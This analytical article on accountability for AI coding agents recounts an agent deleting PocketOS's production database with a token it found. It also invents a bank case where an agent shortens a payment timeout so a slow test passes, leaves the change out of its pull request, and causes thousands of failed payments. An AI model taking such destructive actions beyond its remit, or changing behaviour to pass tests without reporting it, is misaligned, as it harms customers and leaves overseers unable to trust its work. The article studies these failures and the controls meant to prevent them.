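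Railway had given anyone who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their mind, but there was no delay when a program sent the same instruction directly. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48 hours for both. PocketOS had also kept a powerful token where an agent could find it, and the newest backup it could restore by itself was three months old.

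The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the records from card payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, so the permanent loss was much smaller than Crane had feared when writing the post. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the two companies then worked together on better safeguards.

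PocketOS lost time to the disruption, and so did its customers, rental firms that had never chosen to use an agent. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time of the post, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions compensation from anyone. A claim against Anthropic would have been difficult because PocketOS used the model through Cursor and may therefore have had no contract with Anthropic covering that work.

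A permission prompt might have prevented the deletion if somebody had noticed the word "volumeDelete" in a long line of text. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented it even if nobody had been watching, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo. Railway was responsible for providing both safeguards, and PocketOS for using them. A bank that focuses only on the agent's settings could easily neglect the systems the agent can reach.

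### An invented failure at a bank

PocketOS lost its data because an agent did something plainly destructive. For a bank, an ordinary edit may be a greater risk, as in the following invented example.

A bank in London wants to replace an outdated component in its payment software. At 6 p.m. an engineering manager starts 40 Claude Code agents in auto mode and tells them to replace it and keep the tests passing. At 1.12 a.m. one agent finds a slow test and cuts the time the software waits for another bank's reply from thirty seconds to three. The tests pass because they use a simulated bank that replies at once.

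By morning the work is in one pull request covering 212 files. A developer reads the description, which does not mention the waiting time, and approves the change at 7.40. A release manager puts it live at 8.00. Real banks reply slowly during the morning rush, and 18,000 of the first hour's 60,000 payments fail.

The engineering manager authorised the replacement, the developer the merge, and the release manager the release, but none of them chose the three-second waiting time. The bank still can't tell the FCA that nobody is responsible, because a senior manager is accountable for payments, even if they didn't know about the waiting time. That manager would have to show that they took reasonable steps, such as deciding which parts of the software agents could change, who would check the work and how to stop a bad release.

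The records would answer some of the FCA's questions. Version control would show the changed line, the time and the developer who approved it. A saved session would show which agent made the edit and the slow test just before it. But if all 40 agents used the manager's account, other systems' logs might attribute dozens of simultaneous actions in the middle of the night to the manager. Giving each agent a separate identity would prevent that confusion. No record could identify a person who decided to cut the waiting time to three seconds, because no person made that decision.

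| Control | Effect on this failure |
|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | Probably none, since it lets most ordinary edits to project files through |
| Self-hosted sandbox or MCP tunnel | None, because the edit was permitted work inside the project |
| Credentials the agent cannot read | None, because the agent needed no password |
| Separate identity and activity logs | A faster investigation, but the payments still fail |
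| Deny rule on the file that holds the waiting time | Prevents the edit, unless the agent changes the file some other way |
| Required approval from the owner of that file | Probably prevents the release, if the owner reads the change |
| Release to 1% of payments for the first hour | About 180 failed payments instead of 18,000 |

The most effective controls here are a deny rule, which Claude Code offers, and two precautions that banks took with human programmers long before agents existed. The controls Anthropic announced in London would not have helped.

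The tool is partly at fault. The agent changed how payments work, and nobody learned of the change from the pull request's description. Auto mode is designed to leave such edits for a later reviewer, which works poorly if that reviewer has 212 files to read before eight o'clock. Having the agent list its choices, as Osmani does, might have revealed the change, but PocketOS found that an agent doesn't always follow instructions.

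The bank bears more of the responsibility. It had no deny rule to stop agents from editing a critical file, tested against a partner that never replied slowly, accepted a night's work as one enormous change and released it to everyone at once. Better documentation from Anthropic might have prompted the bank to add the deny rule, but it would not have fixed the tests or the release.

If the bank had written the deny rule and Claude Code had failed to enforce it, the fault would be largely Anthropic's, and the senior manager could show that the bank had taken a sensible precaution. The bank would still have to compensate its customers and explain itself to the FCA, and under the standard terms it could recover no more than a year's fees from Anthropic.
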